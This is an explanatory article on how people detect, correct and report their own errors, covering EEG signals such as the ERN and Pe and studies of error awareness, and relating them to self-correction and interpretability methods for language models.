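# Error detection with and without awareness in humans, and what it implies for backtracking in language models

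## Detecting, correcting, reporting and being aware of an error

People often hit the wrong key when they act quickly, and they correct many of these errors within a fraction of a second. Psychologists call the processes behind this error monitoring. Since the 1960s, they have found that a person's brain activity can change after an error, and the person can even correct it, without being able to say that anything went wrong. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now show outwardly similar behaviour. A model working through a sum may write "Wait, that is wrong" and redo the step. It may also write a wrong number, carry on, and reach the right answer without mentioning the mistake.

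A model that writes "Wait, that is wrong" may resemble a person who notices a mistake, or a person whose brain corrects a mistake without the person noticing. Separating these cases requires more precise terms than "notice". An *error signal* is an internal state, in a brain or a model, that differs between errors and correct responses and can influence what follows. *Error detection* is the use of that signal by the system that made the error, whether or not it reports the error. *Correction* is the replacement of a wrong response with another, with or without a report. A *report* is a statement, or a button press standing in for one, that an error has occurred. *Error awareness*, in experiments on people, means the ability to report that one has just made an error. Whether this ability captures conscious experience is a separate question.

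### A slip on the keyboard

Suppose a typist means to write "harvest" but hits the g next to the h. Her brain activity shortly afterwards may differ from what it would have been after the right key, but she finishes the word and, when asked, says she typed it correctly. In this case there is an error signal, but she neither corrects nor reports the error. If the signal also slows her next keystroke, she has detected the error in the sense above, still without correcting or reporting it. She might instead press backspace and then h, but deny a moment later that she made an error, which is a correction without a report. Or she might say "I hit the wrong key" and leave the word as it is because she is in a hurry.

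Less obvious combinations also occur. A typist who replaces a word with a synonym she prefers also removes any error in the original word, even one she never detected. If a spell-checker underlines a word in red, she can report an error that she had not detected herself, even unconsciously. She can also be aware of a wrong letter without reporting it.

Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, counted several of these combinations. In the first of two experiments, 60 practised typists heard words of seven or eight letters and had 1.8 seconds to type each one. After every word they reported whether they had made an error, and the experimenters stressed that a corrected error still counted. The 3,459 words with errors were distributed as follows.

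| | Error reported | Error not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Backspace pressed | 727 | 173 |
| Backspace not pressed | 1,647 | 912 |

So typists did not report an error in about one in five of the wrong words where they had used the backspace. The largest group is words in which typists reported an error but did not try to correct it. The time limit matters here, because Pinet and Nozari counted unfinished words as errors and some typists must have run out of time. In the second experiment, participants also claimed to have attempted a correction on 825 words in which they had not used the backspace.

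The 912 errors with neither repair nor report are harder to interpret. Shalgi and Deouell (2013), in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, separate slips from mistakes. In a slip, the person has the information needed to respond correctly but still responds incorrectly, as when mistyping a familiar word. In a mistake, the person lacks that information, as when guessing the spelling of a new word incorrectly, and this also makes the error harder to detect. Pinet and Nozari chose fairly uncommon words, so some of the 912 errors could be mistakes, which are weak evidence about error monitoring. A language model's failure to flag a false statement is hard to interpret for the same reason, since the model may have no representation of the true one.

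### Rabbitt's finding

The psychologist Patrick Rabbitt began the systematic study of these matters. Rabbitt (1966) gave people continuous tasks with four or ten possible responses and timed their errors, their corrections and the responses before and after them. Errors and corrections were both 100 to 150 milliseconds (ms) faster than equivalent correct responses. The speed of the errors fits the idea that people err when they respond too soon. The first correct response after a correction was slower than usual.

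Participants corrected their errors without being told that they had made them. Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq (2020), in *Errors and Action Monitoring*, explain that these corrections were faster than responses to any signal on the display, so the prompt for them had to be internal. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* adds that external cues did not change correction times in a ten-choice task. It also reports that people could correct 100 per cent of their errors, whereas Vidal and colleagues write of "most" errors. In a later experiment that Vidal and colleagues cite, corrections followed errors by 179 ms on average, while ordinary correct responses took 382 ms. Because the muscles start to contract about 70 ms before a key goes down, the correcting movement began only about 110 ms after the error.

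Rabbitt extended the result from correcting errors to signalling them, which people can do reliably within a fraction of a second (cited in Dumsky, Maier and colleagues, 2025, *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*). According to *What is left after an error?*, skilled typists detect, identify and correct errors even when they can't see their hands or the text.

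Vidal and colleagues argue that a fast correction requires an even faster detection, which comes close to saying that a separate system in the brain checks each action and signals errors. Rabbitt's explanation was simpler. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, report that he compared a decision to votes in a committee, which sometimes acts on the early votes and discovers its mistake when the later votes go the other way. Two of his results support the comparison: people detected fewer of their errors when the stimulus appeared only briefly, and also when the next stimulus followed too soon. On this account, the correct response may be little more than the original decision arriving late. Fast correction therefore shows that the person was processing information about the right response, but it does not settle whether anything represented the first response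 *as wrong*, let alone whether the person knew.

### Reading a brain response from an average

Researchers who look for an error signal directly mostly use electroencephalography (EEG), which records small voltages from electrodes on the scalp. The response to a single key press is usually smaller than the brain's ongoing activity, so it seldom shows in a single recording, but averaging over many key presses reveals it. Dumsky and colleagues, for example, took the recording from 200 ms before each key press to 600 ms after it, set the average voltage in the last 100 ms before the press to zero, discarded stretches with artefacts, and averaged the rest separately for each participant and condition.

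The voltage on trial *i*, at time *t* from the key press, is *x*ᵢ(*t*) = *s*(*t*) + *n*ᵢ(*t*), where *s* is the response that the press evokes on every trial and *n*ᵢ is unrelated activity. Averaging over *N* trials leaves *s* unchanged, but the unrelated activity shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N* because it is positive on some trials and negative on others. A tenth of it remains with 100 trials, and more than a fifth with 20, the average number left in the smallest condition of Dumsky and colleagues.

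Researchers use averages of this kind to obtain the field's two main measures. The error-related negativity (ERN, also written Ne) is a negative deflection over the front and middle of the head that peaks within about 100 ms of a wrong response. The error positivity (Pe) follows at about 200 to 500 ms, further back on the head, and is larger when people report the error.

An average over a set of trials shows that responses to errors and to correct key presses differ, and when they differ. It doesn't show what happened on any one trial, because the formula assumes that *s* is the same each time. If a deflection of 10 microvolts (millionths of a volt) occurs on half the trials and is absent from the rest, the average is 5 microvolts, the same as if a deflection of 5 microvolts occurred on every trial. Fedorov, Levichkina and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of a single trial impact on the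 amplitude*, addressed this problem in recordings from the visual cortex of a sleeping rabbit, where 131 electrical stimulations of the gut produced a clear average response. They sorted the trials by how closely each resembled the average, and concluded that only some of them contributed to it. Their method has a weakness, because picking trials that resemble a shape will bring out that shape even in noise. Even so, an average over errors that people failed to report could show an ERN although many of those errors produced none.

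The average can also mislead when the deflection peaks early on some trials and late on others, because the averaged peak is then lower and wider. Mattes, Porth and colleagues (2023), in *Larger error negativity peak amplitudes for accuracy versus speed instructions*, tested how much this matters in 52 people who were told first to be fast and then to be accurate. The average ERN peaked at −8.4 microvolts under speed instructions and −13.1 under accuracy instructions. Earlier researchers had attributed this difference to deeper processing of errors when accuracy matters. The difference nearly disappeared once Mattes and colleagues accounted for leftover noise and variation in timing, though they acknowledge that they may have missed a small real effect. Researchers can also estimate the response on single trials, but this requires further assumptions about which part of the recording is the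 response.

### How a language model writes, and how to look inside it

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. It takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, usually at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Ordinary generation does not erase tokens, so the model can correct an error only by writing more, and the error remains part of the input for everything that follows.

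A *chain of thought* is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, and a *reasoning model* is a model trained to write long chains of thought. *Backtracking* is abandoning or revising an earlier step. If a model writes that 17 × 24 is 398 and then "Wait, that is wrong, it is 408", it has made an *announced correction*. If it writes 398 and later calculates with 408 without mentioning the change, the correction is *silent*. Announcing a correction can affect what the model writes next, because the word "Wait" becomes part of its input.

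A language model processes text through a series of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, typically thousands long, called the *hidden state*. Each layer updates a token's hidden state using the states of the tokens before it, and the model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's state. Anyone who has the model's files can record every hidden state exactly, on a single run, which no EEG laboratory can do with a brain. Interpreting these numbers is difficult, and researchers have three main tools for it.

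*Probing* reads information out of a model's hidden states. Researchers collect hidden states from many steps they know to be right or wrong, and train a simple classifier, the probe, to tell the two apart. A common probe computes *w*·*h* + *b* from the hidden state *h*, with weights *w* and a constant *b* learned from the examples, and classifies the step as wrong if the result is positive. If the probe does well on new problems, the states carry information that correlates with correctness. But the model may not use this information, and the probe may have detected something else, such as the difficulty of the problem, since hard problems produce more errors.

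In *steering*, researchers change a model's hidden state from *h* to *h* + *αv* while the model is writing. The direction *v* can be, for instance, the average difference between hidden states at wrong and at right steps, and *α* sets the size of the change. If the model then writes "Wait" more often, moving the state along *v* can affect what it writes. A large change can also put the model into states that it never reaches by itself, so the effect of *v* under steering may differ from its effect in normal use.

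In *activation patching*, researchers restore information to see whether the model uses it. They run the model on two texts that differ in one place, say a calculation containing 408 and the same calculation with 398 instead, and save the hidden states from the correct run. Then they repeat the faulty run, but replace the hidden state at one layer and one token with the saved one and let the model compute the rest. If the right final answer becomes likely again, later computation depends on information in that state. If nothing changes, the model may still be using the information, because it can carry the same information in several places.

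Averaging the ERN is most like probing a language model, because it shows only a difference in brain activity that accompanies errors. To learn what the underlying activity does, researchers have to change it and observe the effect on behaviour.

### Report and experience

Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier (2013), in *Assessing error awareness without relying on introspective judgment?*, point out that every study of error awareness asks participants to signal their errors and uses their answers to sort the errors into "aware" and "unaware". In some experiments, people press an extra button only when they notice an error. In others, they judge every response right or wrong. Kirschner, Humann and colleagues (2020), in *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness*, explain that an extra button can bias people towards not reporting errors, especially when the next trial follows quickly,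 so some errors they were dimly aware of are classed as "unaware". People also differ in how sure they want to be before they report an error. Shalgi and Deouell describe this as a threshold on the strength of the internal evidence, and a cautious person with a high threshold will leave errors unreported despite considerable evidence for them.

A language model's statements can also differ from what its internal workings indicate. Researchers can ask a model how confident it is, or calculate its confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. In the studies that Steyvers and Peters (2025) review in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than the stated confidence does.

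In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two kinds of consciousness. Information is *access conscious* when it is available for report, reasoning and the control of action. A state is *phenomenally conscious* when there is something it is like to be in it, as with pain or the feeling of one's stomach dropping at a mistake. The experiments measure report, which is imperfect evidence even of access, because the typist who presses backspace and then denies an error has used some information to control her fingers that she could not report.

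Inferring phenomenal consciousness from a report requires assuming that a person who says "I got that wrong" usually also experiences having got it wrong. This assumption is reasonable for people, since each of us knows the connection from our own case and others are built much as we are. It is much weaker for a language model, which is trained on text full of people saying they were wrong. A model could learn to write such phrases in suitable places without any experience behind them, and perhaps without an error signal. Experimenters can test for the error signal by examining and altering the model's hidden states, but neither the hidden states nor the model's text measures experience directly.

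## The early brain signal that follows errors people do not report

The ERN is the best-known candidate for an error signal that arises without awareness. Two research groups described it in the early 1990s, and others have since found it after errors in many different tasks. It begins at about the time of the wrong response, so Shalgi and Deouell point out that it must depend on information available before the brain can use what the person feels or sees of her own movement. Awareness seems to take longer, so many researchers assumed that the ERN reflects a stage of processing that comes before awareness and does not depend on it.

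Researchers estimate where in the brain the ERN comes from by calculating which electrical source in a model of the head would produce the pattern they recorded on the scalp. O'Connell, Dockree and colleagues, in *The role of cingulate cortex in the detection of errors* (2007), found that a single source in the anterior cingulate cortex accounted for most of the pattern. This region is part of the medial frontal cortex, where the inner surfaces of the frontal lobes face each other. The calculation has no unique answer, because different sources can produce the same pattern. Shalgi and Deouell write that recordings from inside the brain also point to the anterior cingulate, though one study they cite places the source further back within it.

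Correct responses usually produce a smaller negative deflection at the same moment. In the experiment by O'Connell and colleagues, it averaged −1.9 microvolts, compared with −2.7 after reported errors. The two deflections may reflect the same brain activity, in which case the ERN is a larger version of a deflection that follows every response. To show that unreported errors produce an error signal, researchers therefore have to find a larger negativity after those errors than after correct responses.

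### Mismatch, conflict or prediction error

On the mismatch account, the brain compares the response it made with the response it should have made, and the ERN grows with the difference. When the typist hits g instead of h, her brain must therefore hold both the command that moved her finger and the letter she intended, but the correct response becomes available too late to guide the finger.

The conflict account does without this comparison. Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004), in *The Neural Basis of Error Detection*, simulated a choice between two responses with one unit for each. Both units gain activation from the stimulus, and the first to reach a threshold determines which key goes down. Apart from a constant for how strongly the units inhibit each other, conflict at any moment is the product of the two activations:

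conflict = *a*(right) × *a*(wrong)

The following made-up numbers show how this product could change after an error.

| | At the key press | 50 ms later | 150 ms later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of the wrong response | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Activation of the right response | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Conflict | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Conflict peaks after an incorrect key press because the brain continues to process the stimulus and the right response catches up, much like the late votes in Rabbitt's committee. After a correct response, further processing only strengthens the response that has already won, so there is no such peak. The product of the two activations would be the same if they were swapped, so it does not show which response was wrong, and only the timing of the peak distinguishes errors from correct responses.

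According to the prediction-error account, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, detect that things are going worse than expected and signal this through cells that release dopamine. The signal produces the ERN when it reaches the anterior cingulate, which uses it to adjust later responses. Suppose a person expects to be right with a probability of 0.95. If her brain then has clear evidence of an error, the probability falls to 0, and the prediction error is 0 − 0.95 = −0.95. If the evidence is ambiguous, the probability falls only to 0.5, and the prediction error is 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45.

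None of these accounts requires the person to be aware of the error. But they all require some information about the right response, so none of them predicts an ERN after a mistake, meaning an error made because the person lacked that information.

### Equal signals after reported and unreported errors

Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2001) provided the first evidence that the ERN is equally large whether or not people notice their errors. They used the antisaccade task, in which participants have to look to the side opposite a target. People often glance at the target first. Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier (2013), in *Error awareness and the insula*, explain that these glances are easy to overlook because they are short and people correct them at once. Shalgi and Deouell were struck by the implication that the brain could identify the stimulus, work out the right response and register the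 wrong one, all without the person knowing.

O'Connell and colleagues looked for the same pattern in key presses. Their participants saw a stream of colour words and pressed a button for each one, except when a word repeated the previous word or appeared in a colour that did not match its meaning. If they pressed when they should not have, they were to press a second button on the next trial. The 19 participants reported 75.8 per cent of their errors. Only 12 made at least 20 errors of each kind, and the comparison of brain responses includes only those 12. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 31 people in *Error-related negativity and error awareness in a Go/No-go task*. These participants rated their responses as right or wrong and recognised 81 per cent of their errors.

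| Average ERN in microvolts | Reported errors | Unreported errors | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Connell and colleagues | −2.7 | −2.9 | −1.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | −1.32 | −1.09 | 0.24 |
| Wang and colleagues, 4–8 Hz only | −1.18 | −0.70 | −0.15 |

In the first two rows, both kinds of error differ reliably from correct responses but not from each other. This is limited evidence that the two kinds are equal, because with 12 people only a fairly large difference can be detected. If the difference between reported and unreported errors varied across people as much as the difference between reported errors and correct responses did, O'Connell and colleagues needed a difference of about 0.7 microvolts for a significant result. That is nearly as large as the 0.8 microvolts that separated reported errors from correct responses. Participants could also make errors only on repeated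 or mismatched words, so errors and correct presses followed different words, which may explain part of the extra negativity after errors.

For the bottom row, Wang and colleagues kept only the part of the recording that fluctuates four to eight times a second, the theta band, which earlier work had linked to the ERN. This signal was larger after reported errors than after unrecognised ones, and larger after unrecognised errors than after correct responses. They found no effect of awareness in two faster bands, and the statistical evidence for the effect in theta is only moderately strong (*p* = 0.032), so the result needs repeating. If it holds up, the ordinary average obscured a real relation between the signal and awareness.

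O'Connell and colleagues also checked whether people had really missed the errors they did not report. They measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating when people are aroused. The response averaged 0.24 microsiemens after reported errors and 0.08 after unreported ones, and they concluded that people had not consciously processed the unreported errors. But the response was also 0.20 when participants correctly held back, almost as large as after reported errors. It may therefore reflect noticing that the word was special rather than noticing an error.

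### How half-noticed errors end up as "unaware"

Signal detection theory distinguishes a person's *sensitivity*, which is how well she can tell her errors from her correct responses, from her *criterion*, the threshold for reporting an error. Suppose that the evidence for an error varies from trial to trial. On a suitable scale it averages 0 after correct responses and *d*′ after errors, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, and the person reports an error whenever it exceeds *c*. If *H* is the share of errors that she reports and *F* the share of correct responses that she wrongly reports as errors, then

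*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −*z*(*F*)

where *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.02) is about −2.

A person who reports half of her errors and 2 per cent of her correct responses therefore has a sensitivity and a criterion of about 2. Her unreported errors still have an average evidence of 1.2, far above the 0 for correct responses. If she lowered her criterion to 1, she would report 84 per cent of her errors, and the average for the rest would fall to 0.5. Her ability to detect errors would be the same, but the errors that researchers call "unaware" would have much less evidence. If the ERN grows with this evidence, an average over her unreported errors can show an ERN because she partly noticed many of them.

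This can explain why unreported errors produce an ERN at all, but it doesn't so easily explain why that ERN should be equal to the one after reported errors. In the example, the evidence averages 2.8 for reported errors, and a signal that followed the evidence closely would be more than twice as large after reported errors as after unreported ones. For the averages to be equal, either the reports must depend partly on something other than the ERN, or noise must hide the difference.

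### What happens when people say how sure they are

Scheffers and Coles (2000) replaced the yes/no report with a five-point scale from "sure correct" to "sure incorrect". Their participants did a flanker task, in which they responded to a central target while ignoring distractors beside it. The size of the ERN depended on how sure people were that they had made an error. However, Scheffers and Coles had degraded the stimuli, so many of the errors that participants missed may have been mistakes, and no account predicts an ERN after a mistake.

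Later studies disagreed. By 2013, Shalgi and Deouell had counted eleven studies with an equal ERN after reported and unreported errors and six with a larger one after reported errors. In five of the eleven, the average was larger after reported errors, but not significantly so. Wessel (2012), in *Error awareness and the error-related negativity*, attributes the disagreement to differences in design and analysis, above all in how researchers measured awareness. He also suspects that some studies were too small. Orr and Hester (2012), in *Error-related anterior cingulate cortex activity and the prediction of conscious error awareness*, followed this up by pooling 56 people from three brain-imaging studies. They found more activity in the anterior cingulate after reported errors, although one of the three studies had found no difference on its own. Shalgi and Deouell reply that small samples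 may explain why some studies found no difference between reported and unreported errors, but not why unreported errors so often produced a larger negativity than correct responses.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the task matters. In a flanker task, the right response is another key press, which can become active after the error and compete with it. In a go/no-go task, such as the one with colour words, the right response is not to press, so there is less conflict for the ERN to reflect. This explanation fits several findings, but experiments with the antisaccade task have given conflicting results.

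Shalgi and Deouell (2012), in *Is any awareness necessary for an Ne?*, tried to obtain both results in one experiment. They showed 22 students three shapes for 120 ms. The students pressed "yes" if the current target shape was among them or if one of the outer shapes matched the middle one, and "no" otherwise. After each response, the students judged whether it had been correct or an error, then bet one, two or three credits on that judgement. They could win the equivalent of about seven dollars on top of their fee. Shalgi and Deouell reasoned that someone who half suspects an error will not bet much on having been right.

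The students reported 50.1 per cent of their errors and wrongly called about 2 per cent of their responses errors, close to the rates in the example above. Across all bets, the ERN did not differ significantly between reported and unreported errors, as in the earlier studies. Shalgi and Deouell then analysed only the highest bets, in the 12 students who had enough of them. In these trials, the ERN was clearly larger after reported errors, and the deflection after confidently missed errors was indistinguishable from the one after correct responses. With the lowest bets, which provided enough errors in eight students, the deflection was about the same after reported errors, unreported errors and correct responses.

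In the example, when people make an error but bet heavily that they were right, the evidence of the error is far below the criterion. If we average only the unreported errors at least one unit below it, the average evidence falls from 1.2 to 0.5. The disappearance of the ERN is then less surprising, but it does suggest that earlier averages included many errors that people had partly noticed.

Only three students in the experiment placed enough high and low bets to be compared with themselves, so the sure and unsure errors come mostly from different people, and the unsure group was less accurate at the task. The finding that confident misses look like correct responses is also a null result from 12 people, so it is as open to criticism for low statistical power as the findings it is meant to correct. Shalgi and Deouell argue that their students made slips rather than mistakes, because the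 shapes were easy to see and 86 per cent of responses were correct. But that figure covers all responses, and the errors people confidently missed could still be mistakes. The target changed every 22 trials, and a student who had forgotten the current one, or misread a briefly displayed shape, would be sure of a wrong answer and have no information to contradict it.

### Errors about a digit that people did not see

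Charles, Van Opstal and colleagues (2013), in *Distinct brain mechanisms for conscious versus subliminal error detection*, tested whether the ERN depends on seeing the stimulus. They masked a digit to varying degrees, so that participants saw it on only some trials. An ERN appeared only when participants saw the digit, and its size jumped once the digit became visible, however strong the mask was. Even on trials without an ERN, participants judged whether they had made an error better than chance.

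Charles and colleagues explain this by proposing two routes from the stimulus to a decision. A fast unconscious route can start a movement before a slower conscious route has produced an intention. In this version of the mismatch account, the ERN arises when the movement does not match the intention, so it requires a conscious intention to compare the movement with.

However, this is awareness of the digit, and a person can see a digit clearly without knowing that she pressed the wrong key. A person who does not see the digit also has less information about the right response, which would shrink the ERN on any of the accounts. Some information evidently remained, since people could guess their errors. Woodman (2010) found something similar when he hid the target of a visual search. According to Shalgi and Deouell, errors then produced no ERN, although the recordings showed that the hidden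 target still attracted attention. These studies make it unlikely that just any processing of the stimulus is enough for an ERN, but they do not show whether the ERN requires conscious perception or only better information.

### A missed fault in a Chinese character

Most of this evidence comes from tasks that use quick key presses or eye movements. Yin, Li and colleagues (2016) used a slower task in *Neural Bases of Unconscious Error Detection in a Chinese Anagram Solution Task*. Most Chinese characters are made up of several parts, called radicals. Twenty students saw a character's radicals in the wrong arrangement and had two seconds to decide whether they could be rearranged into a real character. In half of the 264 puzzles, this was impossible because Yin and colleagues had altered one radical, for example by adding or removing a stroke. Students were counted as missing the alteration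 if they answered "yes" to such a puzzle and then, when a character appeared on the screen, showed that they had the intact character in mind.

Between 300 and 400 ms after the puzzle appeared, the voltage over the front and middle of the head was more negative when students missed the fault than when they noticed it or when there was no fault. Yin and colleagues estimate that this difference came from the anterior cingulate, and they interpret it as a sign that the brain detected the fault unconsciously.

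The students took about 1.4 seconds to answer, so this wave came about a second before the wrong response. It therefore cannot be a reaction to that response, and it is not an ERN. The wave was also smaller in the puzzles where students noticed the altered radical. If the wave were a response to the alteration, it should be at least as large in those puzzles. It may instead reflect whatever led students to overlook the change, such as reading the altered radical as the familiar one. The study is therefore weak evidence that unconscious error detection extends beyond speeded actions.

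### How independent the ERN is of awareness

Several groups have found that an error-related negativity (ERN) can accompany errors that people do not report. In the colour-word experiments, this signal appeared even in the theta band, where activity also differed with awareness.

If the ERN is larger when people are aware of an error, awareness need not be the cause. *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, a 2020 paper on how speakers monitor their own speech, suggests that the process behind the ERN may trigger awareness, with a stronger response making awareness more likely. Shalgi and Deouell similarly propose that the ERN reflects an early signal that combines with later evidence, such as the feel of the movement, until the total is enough for awareness. They call the ERN a possible prerequisite for awareness, though people can sometimes report errors that produced no ERN.

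One result counts against the idea that people base their error reports on the ERN. Steinhauser and Yeung (2010) used incentives to make people report errors either readily or only when very sure. If reports depended on the ERN, it should have been larger after errors reported under the stricter criterion, because people would have reported only errors with strong evidence. According to Shalgi and Deouell, who had expected this increase, the ERN after reported errors was the same under both criteria.

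The clearest sign of independence would be an ERN after errors that people confidently deny although they had the information to respond correctly. Shalgi and Deouell came closest to testing for this when they analyzed high bets. They found no such signal, but with 12 people they could easily have missed a weak one.

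## The later brain signal and the report of an error

The error positivity (Pe), the slower wave towards the back of the head, is a better guide than the ERN to whether a person will report an error. Dhar, Wiersema and Pourtois (2011), in *Cascade of Neural Events Leading from Error Commission to Subsequent Awareness Revealed*, asked 14 adults to press a second key whenever they noticed they had pressed the first one wrongly. The errors they signalled produced an ERN and then a Pe. Missed errors and correct presses produced no Pe. Murphy, Robertson and colleagues (2012) report in *An electrophysiological signal that precisely tracks the emergence of error awareness* that most studies that ask people to signal their errors have found the same.

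This regularity has at least two explanations. The Pe may be the brain's reaction to an error that the person has already noticed, or it may be part of how she notices it. Yeung and Summerfield point to evidence that the Pe is a variant of the P3, a well-studied positive wave that other researchers describe as a response to striking events. That would fit the first explanation.

### How evidence could add up to a report

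According to the accumulation account, the brain treats "Did I just make an error?" as a decision of its own, which it makes after the response. When the typist hits g instead of h, the first evidence may be that the command for h becomes active too late. Then her finger feels out of place, and a moment later she sees the g on the screen. Klein and colleagues add changes in the body, such as in heart rate, to the possible sources. The brain adds each piece of evidence *e* to a running total,

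*E*(*t*) = *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₜ

and the person becomes aware of the error, and can report it, once *E*(*t*) reaches a criterion *c*.

Suppose the criterion is 10 units of evidence. If an obvious slip adds 4 units every 100 ms, the total reaches the criterion by 300 ms. At 2 units every 100 ms, it takes 500 ms. At half a unit every 100 ms, the total is only 5 after a second, by which time the next stimulus may have appeared, and the error goes unreported. The account therefore explains why people miss some errors and notice others late.

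### Paying people to report more errors, or fewer

Steinhauser and Yeung, in *Decision Processes in Human Performance Monitoring*, asked whether the Pe reflects the evidence that goes into the decision to report an error or the outcome of that decision. Strong evidence usually leads to a report, so they used incentives to shift the criterion for reporting and separate the two.

For the person in the earlier example, whose evidence averages 2 after errors, the two criteria compare as follows.

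| | Lenient criterion (1) | Strict criterion (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Average evidence, all errors | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Average evidence, reported errors | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Share of errors reported | 84% | 50% |

If a brain signal reflects the evidence, its average over all errors should be the same under both criteria, but its average over reported errors should be larger under the strict criterion. If the signal reflects the outcome, it should be the same size after every reported error, and its average over all errors should be larger under the lenient criterion, because the person reports more errors.

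Sixteen people saw two boxes of black and white pixels for 160 ms and judged which was brighter. Half a second after each response, the word "error?" appeared, and they pressed the space bar if they thought they had been wrong. Each accurate judgement of their own response earned two pence. In one condition, missing an error cost ten pence and a false report cost two, and in the other these penalties were reversed. People reported 82.1 per cent of their errors when misses carried the larger penalty and 43.3 per cent when false reports did.

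Unlike the ERN, the Pe after reported errors depended on the criterion. It averaged 1.43 microvolts under the lenient criterion and 4.64 under the strict one, which fits a signal of evidence. However, the Pe over *all* errors also rose, from 0.97 to 2.46 microvolts, where the account predicts no change. Steinhauser and Yeung showed that the rise after reported errors was reliably larger than this general rise, so the general rise can't fully explain it. But their model doesn't explain why the Pe rose over all errors. The Pe after reported errors also more than tripled, whereas in the example it rose only from 2.3 to 2.8.

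They then trained a classifier, much like a probe on a language model, to separate errors from correct responses on single trials using a weighted sum of the voltages at all the electrodes. Its training labels did not show which errors people had reported. Given one reported and one missed error, it still gave the reported error the higher value 62 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. It did about as well (61 per cent) at separating correct responses that people wrongly called errors from those they accepted. The Pe therefore seems to follow what a person believes about her response, even when she is mistaken.

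*Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring* (Desender, Ridderinkhof and Murphy, 2021) cites Boldt and Yeung (2015), who went beyond yes/no reports, for a link between the Pe and graded confidence, or how sure people are that they were right. Evidence comes in degrees, so a signal of evidence should vary with confidence, whereas a signal of the outcome should have only two sizes. But a medium-sized average could again come from mixing trials with a full Pe and trials with none. Desender and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that the Pe reflects the evidence accumulation process itself.

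### When people notice

If the Pe tracks the build-up of evidence, it should come later when people take longer to notice their error. Most earlier experiments could not test this because participants had to wait before reporting an error. Murphy and colleagues used the same kind of colour-word task as O'Connell and colleagues, but asked people to press a second button as soon as they realised their error. They analysed data from 26 people.

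The Pe peaked on average 487 ms after the error, and the second press followed at 573 ms. When the press was late, the Pe also tended to be late. The correlation within each person averaged 0.60, so the timing of the Pe accounts for 36 per cent of the variation in the timing of the press. Single recordings are noisy, and the shared variation exceeded 95 per cent when Murphy and colleagues averaged groups of more than 25 trials with similar press times. Averaging also removes real differences between trials, so the higher figure doesn't describe single errors.

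The size of the Pe predicted whether people would report an error, starting 180 ms after they made it. At its most accurate, the prediction was right about 75 per cent of the time.

Researchers usually align their recordings to the moment of the error, which blurs the average Pe if people notice some errors sooner than others. When Murphy and colleagues aligned them to the second press instead, the average peak rose from 4.17 to 5.33 microvolts. A group of patients could therefore seem to have a smaller Pe than healthy people only because the timing of their awareness differs, as Klein and colleagues point out.

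The Pe was smaller when people noticed their errors slowly, which does not fit easily with the accumulation account. If evidence builds up to a fixed criterion and then stops, the Pe should reach the same height however quickly people notice. Murphy and colleagues suggest that the quality of the evidence and the moment when accumulation starts may also matter, but they did not measure either.

### The insula and the anterior cingulate

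EEG gives precise times but only rough locations. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen, does the reverse. In *Examining the neural correlates of error awareness in a large fMRI study*, Dali, Brosnan and colleagues (2022) analysed data from 402 people who did a version of the colour-word task in a scanner. Participants reported 86.5 per cent of their errors. Brain activity was stronger after reported errors than after unreported ones in seventeen clusters, including one in the insula and one in the anterior cingulate.

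The insula, a region of cortex folded into the side of the brain, processes signals from the body. Earlier studies had linked it fairly consistently to error awareness, perhaps because people partly notice errors through their bodily reactions to them. The larger sample's result for the anterior cingulate agrees with Orr and Hester's pooled result and supports the view that the studies that found no difference were too small to detect one.

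This doesn't settle whether the ERN is larger after reported errors, because the scanner took 2.46 seconds for each image and couldn't separate activity in the first 100 ms from activity a few hundred milliseconds later. Some of the additional activity was in the front part of the anterior cingulate, which other researchers have proposed as a source of the Pe.

Another problem is how Dali and colleagues sorted the errors. They counted an error as unaware if the participant pressed the usual button on the next trial, and as aware if she did anything else. Usually this meant switching to a second button, but pressing nothing would also have counted as aware. The largest cluster, 20 times the size of the one in the insula, was centred on the left postcentral gyrus, which processes touch from the right side of the body. Participants responded with the right hand, so part of the network may reflect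 the act of reporting. Dali and colleagues caution that these regions may not all drive awareness.

### One system or two

If the Pe reflects accumulated evidence, that evidence could come from the ERN. On the two-stage view, the early signal feeds the later one. Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen, for example, proposed that people signal an error when the accumulated conflict behind the ERN reaches a criterion. An error without an ERN should then have no Pe, and people should not be able to report it.

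On the two-system view, the ERN and the Pe belong to separate monitoring systems. The early system needs information about the right response, while the later one can use any evidence that something went wrong. A person should therefore be able to show a Pe and report an error without an ERN, if she has another way of knowing that she erred.

Steinhauser and Yeung's data already suggested that the two signals are only loosely connected. Across single errors, their sizes correlated at only 0.30 on average (9 per cent of shared variation), though noise in the recordings would lower this figure. In the strict condition, the ERN was larger after reported errors than after missed ones, as the two-stage view predicts. But people had also made the reported errors about 60 ms faster. Steinhauser and Yeung suggest that these were hasty responses, after which the right response became active and caused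 conflict. If so, haste could have led to both the larger ERN and the report.

A sharper test requires errors that people can recognise without knowing the right answer. Di Gregorio, Maier and Steinhauser (2018) devised a task that produces such errors and found a Pe without an ERN, but they did not ask participants whether they had noticed their errors. Dumsky and colleagues repeated the experiment and added this question.

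### An error without a known right answer

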